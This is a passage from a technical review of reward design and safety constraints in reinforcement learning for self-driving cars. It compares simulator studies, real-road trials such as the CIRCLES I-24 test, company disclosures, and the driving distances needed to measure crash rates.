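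In the braking test, a vehicle 100 to 300 metres ahead stopped for three seconds. The full method crashed in 1.0 per cent of drives, compared with 24.8 and 24.1 per cent for two of the comparison methods. Its average speed was still 154 km/h, so it must usually have changed lane instead of stopping. The reward encourages this because the car loses 1 point for every tenth of a second below 72 km/h. With braking and acceleration limited to 5 m/s², slowing from 72 km/h to a standstill, waiting three seconds and getting back to 72 km/h takes 11 seconds and loses 110 points before discounting. This is more than the collision penalty, although a crash also loses the reward for the rest of the road.

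### Constraints compared with penalties

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, compared nine methods in MetaDrive. They tested each policy in ten groups of 20 drives, on maps it had not seen in training. The cost rises by 1 when the car hits something or leaves its lane. Six of the methods show the pattern:

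| Method | Reached the destination | Cost per drive |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 71% | 15.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.6 |
| A separate multiplier for each situation | 68% | 3.3 |
| One fixed multiplier | 73% | 4.3 |
| Recovery policy | 78% | 14.2 |
| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.3 |

The last method is the paper's own and uses two multipliers. The first limits the expected cost of the whole drive. The second penalises the policy when a neural network predicts a dangerous state within the next five steps. Rules on speed, time to collision and heading define which states are dangerous.

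Adding a constraint to PPO reduced the cost by 83 per cent, but the car reached its destination slightly less often. The PPO reward subtracts 5 points for leaving the lane but nothing for a collision, so the result shows only that a car crashes less when its training takes crashes into account, not how a constraint compares with a collision penalty.

The methods with separate multipliers and with a fixed multiplier can be compared more closely. Hu and colleagues describe the fixed-multiplier method as a simplification of the other, and its multiplier is in effect a penalty weight. The car arrived more often with the fixed multiplier but had a higher cost. A different fixed value might have given a different balance between arrivals and cost.

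The success rate in Hu and colleagues' study counts every drive that reaches the destination, including those with collisions, so it doesn't measure safety. In 50 drives around a sharp left turn, PPO arrived every time, with an average cost of 3.7. The fixed-multiplier car arrived on 52 per cent of drives, with an average cost of 0.6, and often left the lane to avoid other vehicles. The study's own method arrived every time with a cost of 0.12, but its cost at roundabouts and intersections was slightly higher than the fixed multiplier's.

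*A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison in highway-env, at a four-lane intersection without traffic lights. Here the reward already includes safety penalties. The car loses 50 points for a collision and up to 3 points per step for being within two metres of another vehicle, and it gains 50 for arriving. SAC, a widely used off-policy algorithm, learns from this reward alone. The Lagrangian version adds a constraint on closeness to other vehicles, collisions and contact with the road edge. A violation is a collision or a breach of traffic rules that ends the drive.

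| Method | Completed | Got stuck | Violation | Average speed | Completed drives per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalties only | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 8.5 m/s | 3.6 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 7.6 m/s | 6.0 |
| Recovery policy | 43.0% | 42.0% | 15.0% | 6.5 m/s | 2.9 |
| Full method, fixed filter | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 3.8 m/s | 2.0 |
| Full method, adjustable filter | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.3 m/s | 20.5 |

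The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows why a low violation rate can mislead. The fixed filter had almost the same violation rate as the adjustable one, but only because the car rarely crossed the intersection. With the fixed filter, the car completed two crossings per violation, fewer than with SAC. The adjustable filter relaxes its safety condition when the policy is confident and tightens it when the policy is uncertain, so the car can take more of the safe gaps.

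The constraint also did better than penalties alone in denser traffic, where SAC had violations on 35.3 per cent of drives and the Lagrangian method on 23.1 per cent. The size of the constraint's advantage is uncertain because SAC's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 10.7 percentage points in the first test and 15.8 in the second, and the training curves cover only three runs. Li and colleagues gave every constrained baseline the same cost limit of 0.2, but searched for the settings that gave one version of their own filter the lowest violation rate. A similar search over cost limits or penalty weights might have narrowed the gap.

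In both studies, constraints reduced unsafe behaviour, and ordinary multipliers did little to improve completion in normal traffic. The other methods ranked differently in the two studies. A recovery policy, which takes control whenever the predicted risk passes a threshold, reached the destination more often than any other comparison method in MetaDrive and less often than any in highway-env. A designer therefore can't choose a method from its ranking in one simulator.

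### Why safety and progress conflict during training

An algorithm improves a policy by making small changes to the weights of its neural network. A change that improves progress may reduce safety, even when the two objectives are added together.

Suppose a policy has only two adjustable numbers. Progress improves fastest in the direction (3, 0), and safety improves fastest in the direction (−1, 1). Adding these directions gives a step of (2, 1). A small step changes each objective in proportion to the inner product of the step and that objective's direction. This is 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6 for progress and −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1 for safety, so the car gets faster and less safe.

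Zhang and colleagues look for a step near the summed one that makes the smallest gain across the objectives as large as possible. They let the new step differ from the summed step by up to 90 per cent of the summed step's length. In the example, a step of about (0.6, 2.4) is within this limit and improves both objectives by 1.8.

During training, the car reached its destination more often and crashed less often with this adjustment than with a similar algorithm that lacked it. The study tested no other alternatives, so it doesn't show whether the adjustment works better than a multiplier or a well-chosen penalty. The adjustment also can't correct badly chosen penalties. In this study the car loses 100 points for a collision and 400 for leaving the permitted area, so it loses fewer points by hitting another vehicle than by leaving the area to avoid it.

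### Giving the same penalty more influence

Li and colleagues also changed how much crashes mattered without changing the reward, by having the policy maximise the average of the worst 25 per cent of predicted returns instead of the average of all returns.

For example, suppose a manoeuvre returns 50 points when it succeeds and −50 when it ends in a crash, which happens 5 per cent of the time. The average over all outcomes is 45. The average over the worst quarter of outcomes, made up of the 5 per cent that crash and another 20 per cent that succeed, is 30. Both averages would be 50 if the manoeuvre always succeeded, so the risk of a crash lowers the first by 5 points and the second by 20.

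Without any filter, the policy trained this way had violations on 10.1 per cent of drives, compared with 14.6 and 15.2 per cent for two similar policies trained on the ordinary average. The risk-averse policy also got stuck less often, on 0.1 per cent of drives, so its lower violation rate was not just a result of waiting. Li and colleagues then varied the share of outcomes from 10 to 100 per cent. Smaller shares generally led to fewer violations, but at the smallest share the car treated ordinary traffic as dangerous and tended to freeze. Designers face the same trade-off when they raise a crash penalty.

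The form of a penalty also matters. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, a penalty based on whether the car could still brake safely worked far better than one for low time to collision. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports that developers can tune simulated drivers to specific collision rates, which lets them test a car in both ordinary and dangerous traffic.

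### Traffic made of copies

In self-play, the policy being trained controls many or all of the cars in the simulator, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy improves. The best-known example is Gigaflow, from 2025. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Gigaflow's cars drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). This is 40 times the distance between crashes estimated earlier for American 16- and 17-year-old drivers.

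Comparing Gigaflow with human drivers is misleading because its evaluation also used self-play. Cars that share a policy tend to agree on who should go first, but human drivers don't follow that policy. *TerraZero* (2026) adds that Gigaflow trained entirely on artificial maps, with cars that all responded to the controls in the same way. Researchers who tried to reproduce Gigaflow for the streets of Tartu did not match its performance.

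Distelzweig and colleagues tested a self-play policy in unfamiliar traffic. They trained it with PPO on a simple reward for reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road, then ran it in 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings with several kinds of surrounding traffic. A drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise, the score depends on comfort and position in the lane.

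| Planner | Among self-play cars | Among rule-based cars | Among replayed human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 38.8 |
| PDM, a rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| Simple car-following rules | 20.5 | 15.1 | 12.1 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they trained with. The scores in this table are weaker evidence for that than they appear, because the rule-based planners, which had not trained with any of the traffic, also did worse when it changed. Among replayed drivers, the self-play policy kept 65 per cent of its original score, compared with 71 per cent for PDM and 59 per cent for the simple rules. Much of the drop may therefore reflect harder traffic. Replayed drivers are especially difficult because they don't brake for the car under test.

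The self-play policy and PDM both scored lower among cautious cars than among aggressive ones. The self-play policy's score fell from 58.4 to 44.3, and PDM's fell from 34.0 to 16.5. A designer who tests only with more aggressive drivers could therefore miss a serious weakness.

The choice of traffic can also make an intersection look safer. In the study by Li and colleagues, the other drivers predict movements two seconds ahead and give way according to priority, so they prevent some of the collisions that the trained car would otherwise cause. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) uses more varied traffic, with different driving styles, densities and amounts of hostile behaviour. It also measures collisions in training and deployment separately, which matters because a method can be safe in one and dangerous in the other.

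### Inputs that a real car would not have

Li et al. and Fang et al. both use the exact positions and speeds of surrounding vehicles, taken directly from the simulator. A real car would have to estimate these values, with some error, and might not detect a vehicle hidden behind a lorry.

The closest distance to another vehicle gives some idea of how much error a policy could tolerate. In the first intersection test, this averaged 2.1 metres for SAC, 4.5 metres for the Lagrangian method and 6.3 metres for Li and colleagues' full method with the same type of filter as in the table. A one-metre position error would use up almost half of SAC's average margin but less than a sixth of the full method's. Many drives came closer than these averages.

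Hu and colleagues give their car less information about its surroundings. It measures distances with 30 simulated lidar beams that reach up to 50 metres. If the beams are evenly spaced around the car, neighbouring beams are about four metres apart at a distance of 20 metres, so a traffic cone or a pedestrian could fit between them. Part of the safety cost in their results may therefore come from obstacles the car detected late, and no penalty could remove that part without also making the car drive more slowly.

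### Policies that start from human driving

Reinforcement learning can improve a policy first trained by imitation, but the evidence on safety is mixed. CLEAR's higher driving score, described earlier, reflects progress as well as infractions, so it doesn't by itself show how much safer the car became. The gains Zhu and colleagues measured on NAVSIM depended mostly on the controller.

Rowe and colleagues compared collision speeds for two versions of DrivoR, a camera-based driving model. One learned from recordings of human driving, and the other copied a teacher trained by self-play. The average speed at collision was 5.27 m/s for the first and 1.95 m/s for the second. For the same car, the higher speed means about seven times the impact energy. The version trained on human driving still scored better in the hardest tests, because the other often gave way and got stuck. Rowe and colleagues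 attribute that advantage to a less safe driving style.

This study reverses the usual order by training the teacher with the reward first and using imitation afterwards. The average speed at collision does not measure how often the cars collide, so a car with many gentle bumps can have a lower average than one with a single serious crash.

Human driving can also guide a policy during reinforcement learning. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained only to maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for matching the behaviour predicted by a model of human driving. This shaping reward may make the car easier for other drivers to anticipate, but it can also discourage safe manoeuvres that people rarely make.

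### An experiment that would settle more

None of these studies compares a full range of fixed penalties with a full range of cost limits while keeping everything else the same, and none fine-tunes the same imitation-trained policy with and without a safety penalty.

A researcher could compare penalties and constraints using one algorithm, one simulator and one starting policy. They would train policies with, say, six collision penalties and six cost limits, repeat each several times, and plot every policy's collision rate against its average journey time. If the constrained policies had fewer collisions at the same journey time, the constraint would have an advantage. If both sets of points lay along the same curve, the choice would depend mainly on which setting is easier to tune and explain.

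A test needs about 4,700 independent drives per policy to detect the difference between crash rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent four times out of five at the 5 per cent significance level, which is many more than most published studies use. With 200 drives per policy, the expected result is two crashes for one policy and one for the other.

Distelzweig and colleagues, following Gigaflow, trained one policy that takes its reward weights as an input, and produced aggressive, normal and cautious traffic by changing only those weights. A researcher could vary the collision penalty in the same way and measure its effect without retraining. A single network might blur the difference between similar penalties, so the researcher should also train a few policies separately to check the result, which need not take long in a fast simulator. The researcher should then test all the policies in traffic that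 none of them met in training.

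## What is known from real roads

Only a few published trials have used a reward-trained policy to drive a real vehicle. Most show that the policy can drive, but not how often it would crash. Companies with large fleets have far more driving data, but their cars combine reinforcement learning with many safeguards, so nobody can tell how much the reward affects their crash rates.

### Learning on the vehicle

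In an early trial, *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) did the final training on a real car instead of in a simulator. They trained a small electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre private road. The reward was the car's forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The return was therefore roughly the distance driven before an intervention.

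| Policy | Training on the road | Interventions over 250 m |
|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead at constant speed | None | 11 |
| Learned from raw camera images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | 0 |

These are the best results for each method, on the road used for training. The reward needs no map or measurement of the car's position in the lane, because the safety driver's judgement replaces the penalties. But this makes the reward depend on when the driver intervenes. In simulation, the researchers found that ending episodes cautiously produced a better policy.

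Kendall and colleagues acknowledge that the car could increase its return by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic. They also acknowledge that interventions become rarer as the policy improves, so it has fewer mistakes to learn from. If the driver intervened once every 1,000 km, a car at 10 km/h would drive for 100 hours between interventions.

*From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a later study, used human takeovers in busier conditions. The car needed frequent help during its first 10,000 training steps. Takeovers rose again at about 50,000 steps, when the researchers added pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, so success on a quiet road had not prepared the policy for a busy one. By 80,000 steps, the car could complete its training route alone. It also drove a second route it had not trained on. Two routes show that the method works on a real vehicle,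 but they are far too few to estimate a crash rate.

### The 100-car test near Nashville

In the largest trial, in November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium ran 100 partly automated cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville, on a stretch with almost 300 roadside cameras (*Control of multi-agent systems*, 2023). The cars were meant to save fuel for everyone behind them by smoothing out stop-and-go waves, which form when drivers overreact to small slowdowns.

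The policy controlled speed but not steering. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, give its reward at each step as

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_target)² − c₃E − c₄I.

Here a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed, and v_target is the speed recommended by a central traffic planner. E is the average fuel consumption of the car and the vehicles behind it. I is 1 if the gap ahead is below a minimum or above a maximum, and 0 otherwise. The coefficients c₁ to c₄ weight the terms.

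The researchers reached this formula by trial and error:

| Version | Main change to the reward | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | Cars crashed to avoid penalties and opened very large gaps |
| 2 | One point per step, and a penalty for gaps outside the limits | Crashes and large gaps continued |
| 3 | Fuel use of the 24 vehicles behind also counted | No crashes, but the car kept the largest gap allowed |
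| 4 | Small penalty for the size of the gap | Reasonable gaps |
| 5, used on the road | Penalty for missing the target speed, in place of the gap penalty | Reasonable gaps |

Version 1 had the loophole described earlier, in which a crash ends the penalties. None of the five versions had a collision penalty. Version 3 also lengthened the planning horizon and gave the policy the recent speeds of the vehicle ahead, so it isn't clear which change stopped the crashes.

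Long gaps were a persistent problem here, although most designers worry about short ones, because a car saves fuel by hanging back or stopping altogether. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) gives the penalty weights for a related policy that the team did not use in the 100-car test. At each step, the policy loses 0.005 points for each second of headway, 0.02 times the square of its acceleration, and 0.6 if the gap is outside the permitted range. Shortening the headway by a second therefore gains as much per step as avoiding an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². Leaving the permitted range loses over three times as much as braking at 3 m/s², the hardest braking the policy can choose.

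A filter around this policy brakes when time to collision falls to 6 seconds. To catch steady tailgating, which ordinary TTC misses, the filter overstates the car's own speed v:

adjusted closing speed = v(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_lead.

If the car and the lorry both travel at 25 m/s, the adjusted closing speed is 4.3 m/s, so the filter brakes at any gap below 26 m. But it brakes at only 3 m/s², so at 30 m/s the car would need a gap of at least 94 m to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead braked at 8 m/s². The filter allows a gap of 30 m at that speed. Jang and colleagues explain that the filter was meant to improve training and that the real cars had other safeguards.

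In the 100-car road test, the team used a simpler form of protection: the policy could change only the maximum speed and following distance settings of the car's factory-fitted cruise control. The three distance settings correspond to headways of roughly 1.2, 1.5 and 2 seconds, so the policy could not set a shorter gap, whatever its reward. The cruise control measured the gap and braked. The policy had less control this way, but the team could use nearly 100 cars instead of a few.

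Before the test, the team compared policies in simulation on fuel economy, speed and the number of vehicles the road carried. With 4 per cent of vehicles under learned control, fuel economy rose by 9.1 per cent in one congested scene based on I-24 data. The policy that worked best in congestion slowed free-flowing traffic by more than a quarter, so the team used a second policy for speeds above 60 mph.

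The trial is good evidence that a policy trained in simulation can operate on many real cars at once, but weak evidence about crashes, because the cruise control handled the most dangerous situations and the trial was short. If each of the 100 cars had driven 1,000 km without a crash, the total of 100,000 km would still be compatible with one crash every 33,000 km, more than twice the rate estimated earlier for 16- and 17-year-old Americans.

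### What changes between simulator and road

In their review, Delavari and colleagues list safety guarantees and the move from simulation to reality among the persistent problems. A simulator can differ from reality in what the car sees, how it moves and what other people do.

Sensing is the most obvious difference. In simulation, Kendall and colleagues found little advantage in compressing the camera image before the policy used it. On the real road, where the images were more complicated, compression cut the training needed from 35 episodes to 11.

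One remedy is to put realistic errors into the training data. *DriveZero* (2026) describes DriveRL, a policy that a small fleet has used in real traffic. The developers trained it by self-play, using recorded drives only to set up scenes and destinations. They usually gave it accurate positions for surrounding traffic, but mixed in the imperfect output of a real car's perception system. They also randomized the simulation so that the policy could not rely on exact conditions. On the vehicle, separate modules detect objects, map the road and supply the route. The developers published a video of the system driving on a crowded urban road, which shows that transfer from simulation to real roads is possible but gives no crash rate.

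Real vehicles also respond differently from simulated ones. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) lists five properties that matter in a car-following task: mass, air resistance, engine power, engine response speed and tyre grip. The acceleration-based CIRCLES policy was trained in a simulator where the car carries out every command instantly. With a half-second delay, a car at 30 m/s travels 15 m before it begins to brake, which is half the 30 m gap the filter allows.

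*Beyond Policy Support* reports tests of its policy on a full-size autonomous truck on a snow-covered test track. The truck followed a vehicle, dealt with another that overtook it, and drove round bends. The paper describes these results as qualitative evidence.

A detailed model can cause problems if the reward depends on it. Jang and colleagues explain that when a fuel model includes exact gear changes, the policy can exploit the gearbox of one particular vehicle, which makes an unsteady speed look economical. They trained on a smoother model that better represents a mix of cars.

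Other drivers react to the car in ways that replayed traffic cannot. When a CIRCLES car opens a gap to absorb a traffic wave, drivers in the next lane may move into it. The training simulator had only one lane, so Lichtlé and colleagues tested the finished policy with simulated lane changes calibrated on data from I-24. The policy still smoothed traffic, but less effectively than without lane changes.

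Rare events are the hardest to reproduce, because engineers can simulate only what they have recorded or imagined. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, argues in a 2026 company post that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace experience with nobody at the wheel. Waymo has an interest in this argument, since it has more of that experience than most competitors, but the argument is reasonable. When a safety driver takes over early, engineers can't see what the car would have done next.

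### What companies disclose about rewards

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) confirms that the company uses reinforcement learning. Its driving model trains in simulation, "receiving rewards or penalties based on its actions". A second model, the Critic, flags poor driving in simulation and in recordings from the road. Engineers use the flagged events to create examples of better driving, retrain the driving model and test it again before release.

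Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate layer on the car that checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop". The final safety check is therefore outside the driving policy, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues recommended in 2016. However, Waymo also says that the layer is AI-based and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. Its reliability therefore has to be established partly by testing, whereas the guarantees of the filters described earlier follow from a proof and its assumptions.

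Neither post discloses the terms of the reward, their weights or how often the checking layer intervenes, so an outsider can't calculate the indifference point of Waymo's reward or tell whether it penalises short gaps.

NVIDIA publishes more detail, but only as an example for developers. A guide to its AlpaGym training software suggests this starting reward:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Progress | +1 |
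| Any collision | −10 |
| Leaving the road | −5 |
| Distance from a reference path | −0.01 |

The guide does not specify the unit of progress, which decides whether the reward passes the crash-against-parked test. If progress runs from 0 to 1 over a drive and a collision counts once, a car that crashes halfway scores 0.5 − 10 = −9.5, below a parked car's zero. Driving and staying parked then score the same at 9.5 completed drives per crash. If progress is in metres, ten metres of driving offset a collision. Both calculations leave out the reference path. The guide recommends adding terms for faults developers see in the simulated drives, the trial-and-error method Knox and colleagues criticise.

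NVIDIA says it used reinforcement learning to refine Alpamayo 2 Super, a 34-billion-parameter model that produces both a path and a written explanation. But according to EV Magazine's *Autonomous Driving & Physical AI*, Alpamayo models do not run directly in vehicles. Developers derive smaller driving systems from these large "teachers", so the reward in NVIDIA's example is not necessarily the one behind any car on the road. For an earlier model, Alpamayo-R1, *Training Cars to Reason* lists the reward model as undisclosed.

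Companies also disagree about how much of the driving system should be learned. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo says it tried this approach and found the safeguards insufficient. An end-to-end network can learn from human driving, from rewards or from both, and it can still have a separate safety filter.

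### Why fleet crash rates can't isolate a penalty

By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven more than 170 million miles (about 274 million km) with no human driver. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) compares them with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same cities, and reports 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes in three overlapping categories: those that set off an airbag, those that cause any injury and those that cause serious injury or death. These are the company's own figures from a conference presentation, not a peer-reviewed study or an official count.

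If the figures are accurate, they are strong evidence that the whole service is safer than average human driving in those cities, but they don't isolate the effect of any term in the reward. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, cameras, detailed maps and the layer that checks each path. Human demonstrations, hand-written rules and remote staff can also contribute to the safety of a driverless service. The comparison is also with average human driving, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

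Suppose a policy plans a dangerous manoeuvre once every 10,000 km and the checking layer misses one in 100 of these, so the car crashes once every million km. The company then raises the collision penalty, and the policy now plans a dangerous manoeuvre once every 20,000 km. In the same update, engineers make the checking layer less sensitive to reduce false alarms, and it now misses two in 100. The crash rate is still one per million km, although the policy plans half as many dangerous manoeuvres.

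To measure how a reward penalty affects crashes, a company would have to run two versions of the policy that differ only in the penalty on the same roads. If one version crashed once per million km and the other half as often, each would have to drive about 47 million km to give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The combined 94 million km is about a third of the driverless distance Waymo had covered by the end of 2025.

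Counting the checking layer's interventions would be much faster. If one version produced a dangerous plan every 10,000 km and the other every 20,000 km, driving each for 470,000 km would be enough to detect the difference. But an intervention is only a warning sign, and a policy could learn to satisfy the layer's rules without becoming safer in situations those rules don't cover. A company could publish these counts without revealing its reward.

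### How much driving is enough

By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3 million crash-free km to show that a car crashes less than once per million km. Ten test cars that each drive 200 km a day would need just over four years. One crash in that time would raise the required distance to about 4.7 million km.

A large fleet can cover 3 million km in days or weeks, but the rule only applies if the policy stays the same. Waymo says it retrains its software continuously, so its total distance combines many versions. Older results remain useful if each update changes little, but engineers have to show separately that the changes are small.

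Measuring the rate of deaths takes far more driving than measuring the rate of crashes. If a car crashes once per million km and one crash in 200 is fatal, as assumed earlier, it causes one death per 200 million km. Ruling out a higher rate would take 600 million km without a death. *Traffic Flow Characteristics and Lane Use Strategies for Connected and Automated Vehicle* (2019) cites an estimate by Kalra and Paddock that road testing would need billions of km to reach the desired confidence in a system's safety.

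Another approach is to compare the car with a model of a human driver in the same dangerous situation. IO+'s *TU Delft research makes self-driving cars safer and more human* (2026) describes a model that TU Delft developed with Waymo. It predicts when a person notices the danger and whether they brake, swerve or do both. The researchers compared it with human behaviour in three situations: a vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, an oncoming vehicle enters the lane, and another car fails to give way. Waymo already uses the model as a benchmark for its own cars.

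Such a model gives engineers a result for every simulated emergency, so they don't have to wait for crashes. The results reflect the complete system, so engineers can isolate the policy's effect only by changing nothing else between runs. To test a tailgating penalty, they also have to start the comparison while the car is still choosing its gap. If a car is 10 m behind a lorry at 25 m/s when the lorry brakes hard, neither the car nor a human driver can stop in time. A comparison starting then would rate the two equally, even if a careful human would never have followed so closely.
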